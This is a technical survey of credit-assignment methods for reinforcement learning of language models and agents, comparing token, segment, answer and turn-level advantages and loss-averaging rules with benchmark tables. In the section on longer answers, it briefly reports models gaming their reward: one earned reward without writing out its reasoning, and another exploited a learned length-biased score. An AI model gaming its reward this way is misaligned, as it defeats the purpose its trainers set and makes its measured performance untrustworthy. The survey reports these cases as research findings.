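A language model can return to any point in an answer, because the state is the text so far. VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses this to estimate values without a critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the model writes K = 9 continuations, and their average reward is a *Monte Carlo* estimate of that state's value. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. If the model succeeds half the time from that state, nine continuations give a standard error of 0.17. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it.

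Generating the extra text makes each VinePPO iteration take up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. Accuracy rose as K, the number of continuations sampled per step, went from 1 to 3 to 9. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept all of PPO's other settings, so the comparison isolates credit assignment well, but it changes two things at once because VinePPO replaces the critic and also gives one advantage per step instead of per token.

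Sampling continuations from every token would be impractical. By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens for each AIME problem, so each answer would require 207,000 continuations. Zhang also cites a finding that feeding text back into a model does not exactly restore the computation that produced it, which can add noise to these estimates.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, end a segment after every five tokens to which the model gave a low probability, since these are the points where the answer could have gone differently. They estimate the value at each boundary from nine continuations and apply the segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this gave 56.7 per cent accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 45.7 for GRPO. However, most of that gap does not depend on segment values, because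 GRPO reached 53.6 per cent when it also updated only low-probability tokens.

Segments with two low-probability tokens did slightly better than segments with five, while segments with a hundred did much worse. Like the results in MA-RLHF, these suggest that valuing single tokens is unnecessary. The two sets of results differ on whole answers, which gave the highest reward-model score on summaries in MA-RLHF. A maths solution can fail because of one step, so using a single advantage for the whole solution may lose more information than it does for a summary. Coarser segments also have fewer boundaries from which to sample continuations, so the test varied the amount of sampling along with the segment size.

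For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues arrange the continuations in a tree. The model writes six versions of the first segment, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of those. The value of a segment is the average reward of the answers that contain it, and its advantage depends on how that value compares with the values of the other five versions written from the same point. Training can use all of these texts, so none are sampled only to estimate values.

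The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the MATH500 benchmark for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three limits on the length of an answer.

| Limit in tokens | Before training | GRPO | Tree of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The advantage over GRPO almost disappears when the model is allowed to write longer responses. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns from finer-grained credit to reach the answer more directly, which matters most when responses must be short.

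Zhang's survey describes two other segment methods. TEMPO also branches answers into a tree, but passes values back from the endings with temporal-difference corrections. SCAR gives each segment its *Shapley value*, the average difference it makes across every order in which the segments could be added. Calculating this exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n segments, so SCAR estimates the value from a sample.

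### One value for the whole answer

SPPO goes to the other extreme. Its critic looks only at the prompt and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token in the answer then gets the advantage

A = R − V(prompt)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The importance ratios and clipping remain token by token, as in GRPO, but SPPO needs only one answer per prompt.

The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

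| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO with a token critic | 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 8 | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 1 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion critic | 1 | – | 58.6 |

SPPO scores only about a point higher than GRPO, but Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster, mainly because it generates fewer answers. Predicting whether a prompt is solvable also seems easy enough for a small critic.

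PPO with a token critic made the smaller model slightly worse. Giving that critic SPPO's loss function did not help, so the loss was not the cause. The researchers also tried both methods on five simulated control tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. PPO's success rate stayed low on a one-legged robot and on a car that has to rock its way up a hill, while SPPO learned both tasks. They did not test PPO with the repairs that Yuan and colleagues proposed. The comparison therefore shows that one value per prompt beats an ordinary token critic, but not how it compares with a carefully trained one.

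SPPO's critic is far from exact. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the measured success rates of 200 prompts, and it predicted about 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved. A failed answer to such a prompt therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, even though failure was likely. These updates cancel on average, but they add noise. By contrast, GRPO gives a zero advantage when every answer in the group fails.

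### Noise in the advantage and noise in the gradient

Wang and colleagues state that variance grows in proportion to length in token-level PPO but does not depend on length in SPPO. The claim about SPPO is correct for the advantage itself, because R − V(prompt) varies only with R, and the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 1/4 for an answer of any length. However, the advantage in their version of PPO is R − V(sₜ). If the critic predicts probabilities, this lies between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot keep growing with length either.

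The policy's update does not use the advantage alone. It multiplies it by a sum over all the tokens:

g = (R − V) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum behaves like a random walk, so the variance of the gradient grows with the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely options with its own adjustable score, as in the first section. Each token adds 1/4 to the average squared length of the sum. If the advantage is 1/2 or −1/2, its variance is 1/4 whatever the number of tokens, but the average squared length of g is 62.5 for 1,000 tokens and 625 for 10,000. Zhang's survey gives the same rule, that gradient variance is proportional to the number of actions times the variance of the reward.

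SPPO's gradient has this form, so its noise also grows with length. An exact token critic would avoid most of the growth. In the three-token example, the exact critic's squared advantages add up to 7/64 on average. Answer-level credit gives each of the three tokens an average squared advantage of 7/64, for a total of 21/64. For an answer of T tokens, the answer-level total is T times the exact critic's. Answer-level methods have this extra noise in exchange for avoiding the errors of a real token critic.

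The Optimal Token Baseline reduces the noise without valuing the text written so far. It starts from GRPO's group of answers but replaces the group's mean reward with a weighted mean:

Bₜ = Σᵢ RᵢWᵢₜ / Σᵢ Wᵢₜ

The weight Wᵢₜ is the *energy* of answer i up to token t, the sum of the squared gradients of its tokens so far. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and an energy of 1, and a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and an energy of 3. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, and the weighted mean is 0.25. Subtracting the weighted mean gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. The noisier answer gets the advantage of smaller magnitude, and the total squared gradient is 0.75, compared with 1 under the ordinary mean.

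Computing the true gradient for every token would be too slow, so the method estimates each token's energy from the model's output probabilities as

1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σᵥ π(v)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With two possible tokens, this is 0.5 if they are equally likely, but 0.0002 if the model picks a token with a probability of 0.99. A long, confident answer can therefore have less energy than a short, uncertain one. Within some groups, longer answers did have less energy, and training collapsed early when the researchers used length in place of energy.

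The baseline is optimal only under several approximations, including that the gradients of different tokens in an answer point in similar directions. It is also the same for all answers in the group at a given position, so it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones.

The table compares the best scores that GRPO, a version with a single energy-weighted baseline per prompt, and the full method reached during training. The first two rows are for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the last two are for a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code.

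| Test | GRPO | One baseline per prompt | One baseline per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| AIME 2025, with code | 18.5 | 21.2 | 28.1 |
| AIME 2024, with code | 27.6 | 30.6 | 41.5 |

In the tests with code, the strongest competing method was SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid attempts and scored 26.7 and 37.9. The main practical gain was that groups of 4 answers performed about as well as groups of 32, which cut generated tokens by 66 per cent without code and 68 per cent with it.

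### Token critics with better training

Work from 2026 suggests that the failures of token critics depend on how designers build and train them. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that a conventional critic's internal representation and training target do not match how the policy uses earlier text. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic reason in writing before scoring the chance of success from 0 to 10. The critic also needs information about the policy, because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to finish the same partial solution correctly. Without this information, even GPT-5 estimated values poorly.

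*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional token critic but trains it more carefully. Before reinforcement learning, the critic learns from answers by models of different strengths, so that it sees enough long correct answers. During reinforcement learning, its learning rate is five times the policy's. For an answer of T tokens, the policy uses λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T), so the first token still receives about half of the final reward's weight.

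The table compares this method with GRPO-X, a modern version of GRPO, when both generate several answers per prompt. The scores are averages over each model's benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO-X | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 85.1 | 87.3 |

A group of answers already shows how hard the prompt is, so the critic mainly helps here by distinguishing between tokens. In the first three rows, S3AC also used its critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, which helped it further. The largest model was trained without this selection, so its gain of 2.2 points is the clearest evidence for token-level values.

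With one answer per prompt, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9 with S3AC, while two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. S3AC's critic estimates each prompt's difficulty, which those two methods could not do. SPPO's simpler critic would also provide this estimate, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues did not test SPPO, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain came from valuing the tokens within an answer.

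## How averaging over tokens changes what is rewarded

A token-level method needs a rule for combining the loss terms of answers with different lengths, whether its advantages come from a critic or from a group of answers.

Three forms are common. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, then over answers. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), sums all the terms and divides by a fixed constant. In the table, G is the number of answers, Tᵢ the length of answer i, N the total number of tokens, M a constant such as the maximum length, and ℓᵢₜ the clipped term for token t of answer i.

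| Form | Objective | Weight of a token's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per answer (GRPO) | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | Aᵢ / (G·Tᵢ) |
| Mean over tokens (DAPO) | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | Aᵢ / N |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | (1/(G·M)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | Aᵢ / (G·M) |

In the first update on a new batch, every importance ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so the gradient of ℓᵢₜ is Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ). Multiplying this gradient by the factor in front of the sum gives the weights in the last column. A token's weight depends on the length of its own answer only in the first form.

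### A short answer and a long one

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt, two correct and two wrong, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer an advantage of −1. The correct answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 450 each, so N = 2,000. Let M = 2,000 as well. The table shows the weights for the two correct answers.

| Form | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
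|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per answer | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean over tokens | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fixed constant | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |

With the mean per answer, each token of the short correct answer gets ten times as much encouragement as each token of the long one. If the 100-token and 1,000-token answers are instead the two wrong ones, the values keep the same size but become negative, so each token of the long answer gets a tenth as much punishment as each token of the short one. The other two forms weight all these tokens equally, so the long answer contributes ten times as much in total as the short one.

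### Which form matches the expected reward

Dividing every answer's loss by the same fixed constant is consistent with maximizing expected reward, because it changes only the size of the update. The REINFORCE gradient, which Shen and colleagues derive from the expected reward, does not divide by length, so a longer answer has more terms and its larger total contribution is correct.

Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives an update in the same direction as dividing by the fixed constant. The step sizes differ because the token count N grows as answers get longer. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, remove much of that difference.

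The mean per answer optimises something else. For any score f(y) that does not depend on the model's parameters, the average of f(y) ∇ log π(y) is the gradient of the average score. Dividing by length therefore trains the model to raise the average of

(R − b) / |y|

where R is the reward, b is the group's mean reward, held fixed during the update, and |y| is the answer's length. With b = 0.5, the scores are 0.005 for a short correct answer, 0.0005 for a long correct one, −0.0005 for a long wrong one and −0.005 for a short wrong one. Subtracting a baseline usually leaves the average update unchanged, but here it does not, because b/|y| differs between answers.

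This bias matters when the text so far already settles whether the answer will be correct. After an error that the model cannot repair, every further token moves −b/|y| closer to zero, so training favours writing more, but once the model has solved the problem, training favours stopping. If answers of every length are equally likely to be correct, the pressure to shorten correct answers and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones cancel on average, so the bias does not always make answers longer.

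*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that difficult training problems lengthen answers because they produce more wrong answers, and dividing by length penalizes long wrong answers too little. But as wrong answers become more common, each one's advantage also shrinks in magnitude. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26, so the 15 wrong answers together have the same weight as the correct one. Difficult problems may lengthen answers simply because they take more work to solve.

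### Do wrong answers grow?

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, on competition maths problems. Answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward rose, but after it levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, while accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra maths pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

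Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the experiment changed two things. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, but it does not directly favour long or short answers to the same prompt. The division by length is therefore the more likely cause.

The same bias may affect earlier results with PPO. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so the division is harmless.

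Other studies also found longer wrong answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with both kinds of mean. With the per-answer mean, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, and training was unstable. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect on school maths. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average wrong answer had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct one stayed at 212. These averages come from only 100 test problems, so the increase could be due to chance.

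*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model gave longer answers when trained on both correct and wrong answers than when trained on correct ones alone. This fits the explanation that answers grow longer because of how training penalizes wrong ones.

### Why DAPO averages over tokens

DAPO raises two objections to the mean per answer. It gives little weight to each token of a good long answer, so the model learns less from long reasoning. It also barely punishes the gibberish and repetition often observed in very long answers. In the paper's runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, the mean per answer led to an unhealthy rise in answer length and entropy, and the mean over tokens restrained both.

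The developers added their changes one at a time, together raising the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 50 per cent. Averaging over tokens raised it by only one point, from 41 to 42, though they say it also made training more stable. They had already added a penalty for overlong answers, which may have had some of the same effect. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) adopted the same form of averaging in the same month.

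### Tests that change only the averaging

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, compared the three forms using the same advantages in every run. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles and on maths. The table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, for each form and for their own method, VL Norm.

| Form | Countdown, 3 billion | Countdown, 7 billion | Maths, 3 billion | Maths, 7 billion |
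|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per answer | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Mean over tokens | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Fixed constant | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| VL Norm | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On maths, the three standard forms scored within a point of one another. On Countdown, the mean per answer did best, even though it does not match the expected reward, and the fixed constant did worst.

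He and colleagues attribute this to noise. They sampled 128 answers to one question and confirmed the previous section's rule that gradient variance grows with answer length. Forms that give long answers a larger total weight are therefore noisier. For the four answers in the example above, their formulas give the mean over tokens and the fixed constant about 1.4 times as much noise relative to the gradient as the mean per answer.

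VL Norm is meant to combine low noise with an unbiased update. It weights each answer's gradient by

(1/M) · (1/Tᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ)

so the weights in a group always add up to 1/M. The proof that this is unbiased assumes that gradients from short and long answers have the same average. That is not true in general, since length is part of what the model chooses. Within a group, VL Norm's weights are in the same proportions as GRPO's, so a long wrong answer still gets less punishment per token. What it does change is that groups of long answers no longer count for less than groups of short ones.

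*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also varies only the averaging. It averages separately over the tokens of all correct answers and the tokens of all wrong answers, then weights each mean by the number of answers it covers. Two wrong answers of different lengths therefore get the same punishment per token, but this punishment still falls if all wrong answers get longer.

The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training, in per cent. DAPO-17k and Polaris are sets of maths problems.

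| Model and training set | Mean per answer | Mean over tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the mean over tokens suits the first model and the mean per answer suits the second. The final scores support this in three of the four rows. They argue that the first model's answers varied more in length, which makes equal weight per answer more harmful. In the second model, wrong answers were longer than correct ones by a wider margin, so the mean over tokens put more weight on punishment. Nohara and colleagues' results agree with the first point. The model that became unstable with the mean per answer had more than twice as much relative variation in answer length within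 a prompt as a model that trained stably.

The extra weight on punishment is present even in the exact gradient of expected reward, because longer answers have more terms. The problem it causes is noise, as with a poorly chosen baseline, although Huang and colleagues call it a bias and *EviRover* (2026) makes the same objection for models that use tools.

Weighting the baseline by length would remove the imbalance and keep equal weights for all tokens. In the example, the two correct answers contain 1,100 of the 2,000 tokens, so the length-weighted mean reward is 0.55 instead of 0.5. Each token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.45 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.55, so the totals are 495 and −495. The energy-weighted baseline in the previous section does nearly the same when all tokens have similar energy.

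### Longer answers and better reasoning

Answers still grow somewhat when training does not divide by their length. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, answers under Dr. GRPO grew while the reward rose, which suggests the extra text was useful. The growth that continued under GRPO after the reward levelled off is the part most plausibly due to averaging. None of these studies measures how much of the growth each cause explains.

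GRPO can also make answers shorter. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), a model that started with long, repetitive reasoning about code wrote shorter answers as its reward rose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. The task and the model's initial behavior can therefore outweigh the bias toward long wrong answers.

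Small preferences in the reward can also change answer length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained models on a learned score that favoured short answers, and corrected that preference to different degrees. Answer length changed by −35 to +34 per cent, depending on the strength of the correction. The paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to the model exploiting the score.

Nohara and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how much length helps. They trained three models, penalising long answers with varying strength. On many benchmarks, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5 per cent without a penalty, when its answers averaged over 12,000 tokens. The unpenalised run used the mean over tokens, so answers can grow past the most useful length even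 when training does not use the mean per answer.

On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. Nohara and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each model's most common answer over many attempts at a problem. This accuracy kept rising at lengths where average accuracy had stopped improving, because individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often.

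## Agents whose every turn is made of many tokens

An agent fixing a software bug might write a few hundred tokens of reasoning and end with a command to search the code. A program executes the command and returns the result, which the agent reads before writing again. After many such turns, the tests pass or fail, and this outcome is the only reward.

According to Zhang's survey, an agent's attempt at a task typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one set-up, agents that fixed real software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails because of a wrong command at turn 3, GRPO gives the same negative advantage to that command and to dozens of sound later ones.

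One can treat the task as a decision process in which each action is a complete turn. The state then includes the conversation so far and the condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. A web page may change or a tool may fail between turns, so the return also depends on random events that are absent from plain text generation. Credit assignment then means identifying which turns changed the chance of success and which tokens within those turns did so.

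### When the record cannot settle the credit

Suppose an operator keeps a server running by restarting it when a warning light is on and clearing its cache when the light is off. The operator always succeeds. The log doesn't record the light, so it shows two actions that both always work.

Two worlds fit this log. In the first, restarting always works, but clearing the cache works only when the light is off. In the second, clearing the cache always works, but restarting works only when the light is on. If the light is on half the time, always restarting succeeds 50 percentage points more often than always clearing the cache in the first world, and 50 points less often in the second. Zhang uses an example of this form to prove that text histories, actions and rewards may leave even the sign of an action's credit undetermined.

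A command's effect is hard to estimate from a log when something outside the log influenced the choice of command. If an agent samples commands from the recorded text alone, its choices are random given that text, so enough attempts can reveal each command's average effect. This may not be true of logs from human operators, or from agents that saw more than the log contains.

Zhang also proves that restoring the environment allows credit to be measured without bias. The experimenter returns the environment to its state before the action, tries the action and an alternative from that state, continues both runs with the same policy, and averages the difference in reward. Feeding the old text back into the model is not enough if a file or web page has changed since.

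### Discounting by the turn

*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler agent that writes short commands such as "walk to kitchen". Earlier methods, including TWOSOME, assigned a single advantage to each whole command. But if the available commands differ only in their last word, only the choice of that word can affect the outcome, so an exact token-level critic would give all the credit to "kitchen" and none to "walk" or "to".

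A simple way to train such a critic is to treat every token as a step, give no reward until the command is complete, and apply the usual discount at each token. Discounting per token changes the objective. If an attempt has ten turns of 50 tokens each, a discount factor of 0.99 per turn leaves about 90 per cent of the final reward, while the same factor per token leaves 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent.

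Discounting by the token also favours short commands. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first token of a five-token command that earns a reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 0.73. The first token of a ten-token command that earns a reward of 1 has a value of 0.95⁹ = 0.63. The agent therefore learns to prefer the shorter command, although the longer one earns more.

Wen and colleagues' remedy is to discount only between commands. If V(o, w₁…wⱼ) is the value after observation o and the first j tokens of a command, the critic moves it toward

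V(o, w₁…wⱼ₊₁) if the command continues, and
r + γV(o′) if token j completes the command,

where r is the reward and o′ the next observation. Majeed and Hutter's conversion in the first section spread one discount over the small choices by using γ^(1/d) for each. That requires knowing the number of choices d in advance, while Wen and colleagues' rule works for commands of any length.

Their method, POAD, combines this rule with PPO. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model in a kitchen game and a household simulator, where the agent chose from about ten commands of five to ten tokens each. Averaged over three runs, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and ended with similar or higher returns. Discounting per token did worse. The gap was larger in a programming task with actions of up to 128 tokens, which is consistent with the error growing with length.

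TWOSOME differs from POAD in more than the unit of credit, since it also restricts the agent to a list of valid commands and adjusts their probabilities for length. A test on the household task better isolates the effect of the discount. Wen and colleagues kept the discount factor between commands at 0.95 and lowered the factor within commands in steps from 0.95 to 0.5. The agent fell further behind POAD as they lowered it. When they removed the discount between commands, both POAD and TWOSOME did much worse, possibly because a slow solution is then worth as much as a quick one.

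### Comparing actions from the same state

Restoring an environment to an earlier state takes extra runs, but separate attempts at a task sometimes reach the same state on their own. GiGPO (Lang Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the actions taken from such shared states, in addition to comparing complete attempts as GRPO does. Suppose an agent reaches the same view of a kitchen in four attempts. In two, it opens the fridge and later succeeds. In the other two, it opens a drawer and later fails. Opening the fridge then gets positive credit relative to opening the drawer, whatever else happened in those attempts.

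The method needs neither a critic nor extra runs. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's published results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two common benchmarks. The model succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, compared with 72.8 per cent when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rates were 67.4 and 56.8 per cent.

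If a state occurs only once, the action taken there can't be compared with other actions from the same state. Two states that look the same may also differ in something the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Comparing actions across them then mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the hidden difference.

### Updating the last turn first

*SeeUPO* treats each turn as the action of a separate virtual agent, with all agents sharing the final reward. It updates the policy for the last turn first and works backwards, because the best action in an early turn depends on how the agent will act in later turns.

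Let A be an attempt's reward minus the average for its group. The method updates the turns from last to first. It uses A for the last turn, and for each earlier turn it multiplies A by the importance ratios of all the later turns. If the update has made the last turn 10 per cent more likely, the turn before it gets 1.1A. This corrects for the fact, discussed in the section on importance ratios, that the old policy wrote the text after each token. But as long as the ratios stay near 1, every turn in a successful attempt gets almost the same positive credit, so the correction does little to separate good turns from bad ones within an attempt.

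The paper proves that the procedure never lowers the expected reward and converges to the best policy. The theory assumes a separate policy for each turn, but in practice all turns share one network, so an update for one turn also changes the others. The paper argues that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently at each turn.

It also argues that current methods without a critic lack such a guarantee when a task has several turns. GRPO's group average estimates the value of the starting state, V(s₀), but the right baseline for turn t is the value of the state at that turn, V(sₜ). This difference biases PPO's clipped objective. However, the paper also finds that REINFORCE with a group baseline converges if there is no discounting. It considers that condition hard to meet in multi-turn tasks, but a task with a turn limit and one final reward meets it easily.

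The table shows average success rates, in per cent, for a 14-billion-parameter model. In AppWorld the agent operates simulated apps, and in BFCL v4 it calls software functions.

| Method | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| SeeUPO, first turn first | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SeeUPO, random order | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| SeeUPO, advantages not rescaled | 39.9 | 54.3 |
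| SeeUPO, advantages rescaled within each group | 62.4 | 58.2 |

Updating the last turn first did best, as the theory predicts, but updating the first turn first also beat the other methods by a wide margin, so most of the gain does not depend on the backward order. Whether a version keeps the convergence guarantee is also a poor predictor of its score. The standard version rescales advantages across the whole batch, which according to the paper preserves the guarantee. Rescaling them within each group breaks the guarantee but hardly changed the results. Leaving them unscaled preserves it, but success on AppWorld fell to about GRPO's level.

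### Turns that weigh more because they are longer

Even when each turn has its own credit, the loss has to combine the credits of all the turns. Averaging over all tokens, as many programs do with whole answers, gives longer commands more weight. In *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a six-token command with a credit of 0.6 adds 3.6 to the total, while a three-token command with a credit of 1 adds only 3.

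On ALFWorld, commands of 17 or more tokens had an average weight of 1.35, compared with 0.95 for commands of six or fewer. This ratio of 1.4 is smaller than the difference in length alone would produce, so something else must partly offset the effect of length.

Their fix is to average over the tokens of each command first and then over commands, as POAD's objective already did. As with whole answers, dividing by length favours short good commands and long bad ones. With three runs per setting, the fix nevertheless raised the success of their method, FACTOR, from 90.3 to 92.0 per cent on ALFWorld, from 80.4 to 82.4 on WebShop, and from 45.1 to 48.9 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Lower noise is a possible reason, as in the earlier tests on whole answers.

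FACTOR first credits each command with the temporal-difference error from one turn to the next, using the baseline b in place of the starting state's value and setting the value after the last turn to zero. The credits therefore add up to the total reward minus b, which is the advantage of the whole attempt. Errors in the critic can shift credit between commands but cannot change the total. To train the critic, FACTOR restores the environment at up to two points in each attempt and runs four continuations from each.

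It then divides each command's credit among the tokens in that command. A frozen copy of the model is given the environment's reply and recomputes the probability of each token. Tokens that become more likely get larger weights if the command's credit is positive, and tokens that become less likely get larger weights if it is negative. The weights average 1, so the command's average credit stays the same. The method does this only from step 11 to step 49 of the 150 training steps, and otherwise weights all tokens in a command equally.

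The main comparison is with SERL, an earlier method that also uses hindsight scores but starts from one advantage for the whole attempt. SERL's token weights need not average 1, and in 28 per cent of commands their average differed from 1 by more than 10 per cent. The table shows percentage success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
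| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL without token weights | 88.7 | 78.8 | 42.6 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR, equal credit for all commands | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| FACTOR, command credits shuffled | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| FACTOR, equal shares for tokens | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

The largest improvement over GRPO came without either method's refinements to credit assignment. SERL without token weights was 7 to 14 points ahead of GRPO. This version still has an extra loss that trains the agent to imitate the copy of itself that saw the environment's reply.

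FACTOR adds another two to four points to SERL's results. On ScienceWorld, shuffling the credits among an attempt's commands removed nearly all of that gain, so the gain depended mostly on which command received which credit. On WebShop, shuffling made no difference, although giving all commands equal credit lowered success by two points. The WebShop result is therefore weak evidence that FACTOR finds the turns that matter. On ALFWorld, FACTOR's advantage over SERL grew with the length of the attempt, from 0.4 points for attempts of at most five commands to 5.6 points for those with more than 20.

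The token shares did not help on ALFWorld, but they did on the other two benchmarks. To check whether more important tokens received larger shares, Ma and colleagues replaced some tokens in ALFWorld commands with similar words and let the agent continue. For commands with positive credit, replacing the quarter of tokens with the largest shares lowered the return by 13.7 points more than replacing the quarter with the smallest. Verbs and object names tend to have large shares and to matter most in a command, so a method without hindsight might also have found the important tokens.

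### One value for the turn and another for each token

VETTA, Chen and colleagues' method, trains a critic with two outputs. One estimates the value before each turn, and the other estimates the value before each token. Each produces its own advantages by GAE. The method then combines them as

A = A(turn) + α · [ A(token) − average of A(token) over the turn ]

The token part averages zero within each turn, so the turn's advantage determines the average credit and α determines how much each token's credit can differ from that average. The discount factor and λ are both 0.95 per turn but 1 per token, which avoids the problem that Wen and colleagues identified.

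In one ALFWorld attempt, for example, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It took one turn each to walk to a desk, pick up a book and switch on the lamp, and it received a reward of 10. The three turns had advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. In the second command, the token part raised the credit for "take" by 0.18 and lowered the credit for "from" by 0.70. In the third, it raised the credit for "desklamp" by 0.42, to a total of 2.30. All these words still had positive credit because the turn's advantage was larger than any of the adjustments.

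The adjustments do not measure what each word contributed. With λ = 1, the return enters every token's advantage equally and cancels, which leaves

average estimate over the turn − estimate before this token

The word "from" lost credit because the estimate was already above average when the agent reached it. If the estimates before four tokens are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, their average is 0.5. The first two tokens each get +0.3, although only the second raised the estimate, and the last two each get −0.3.

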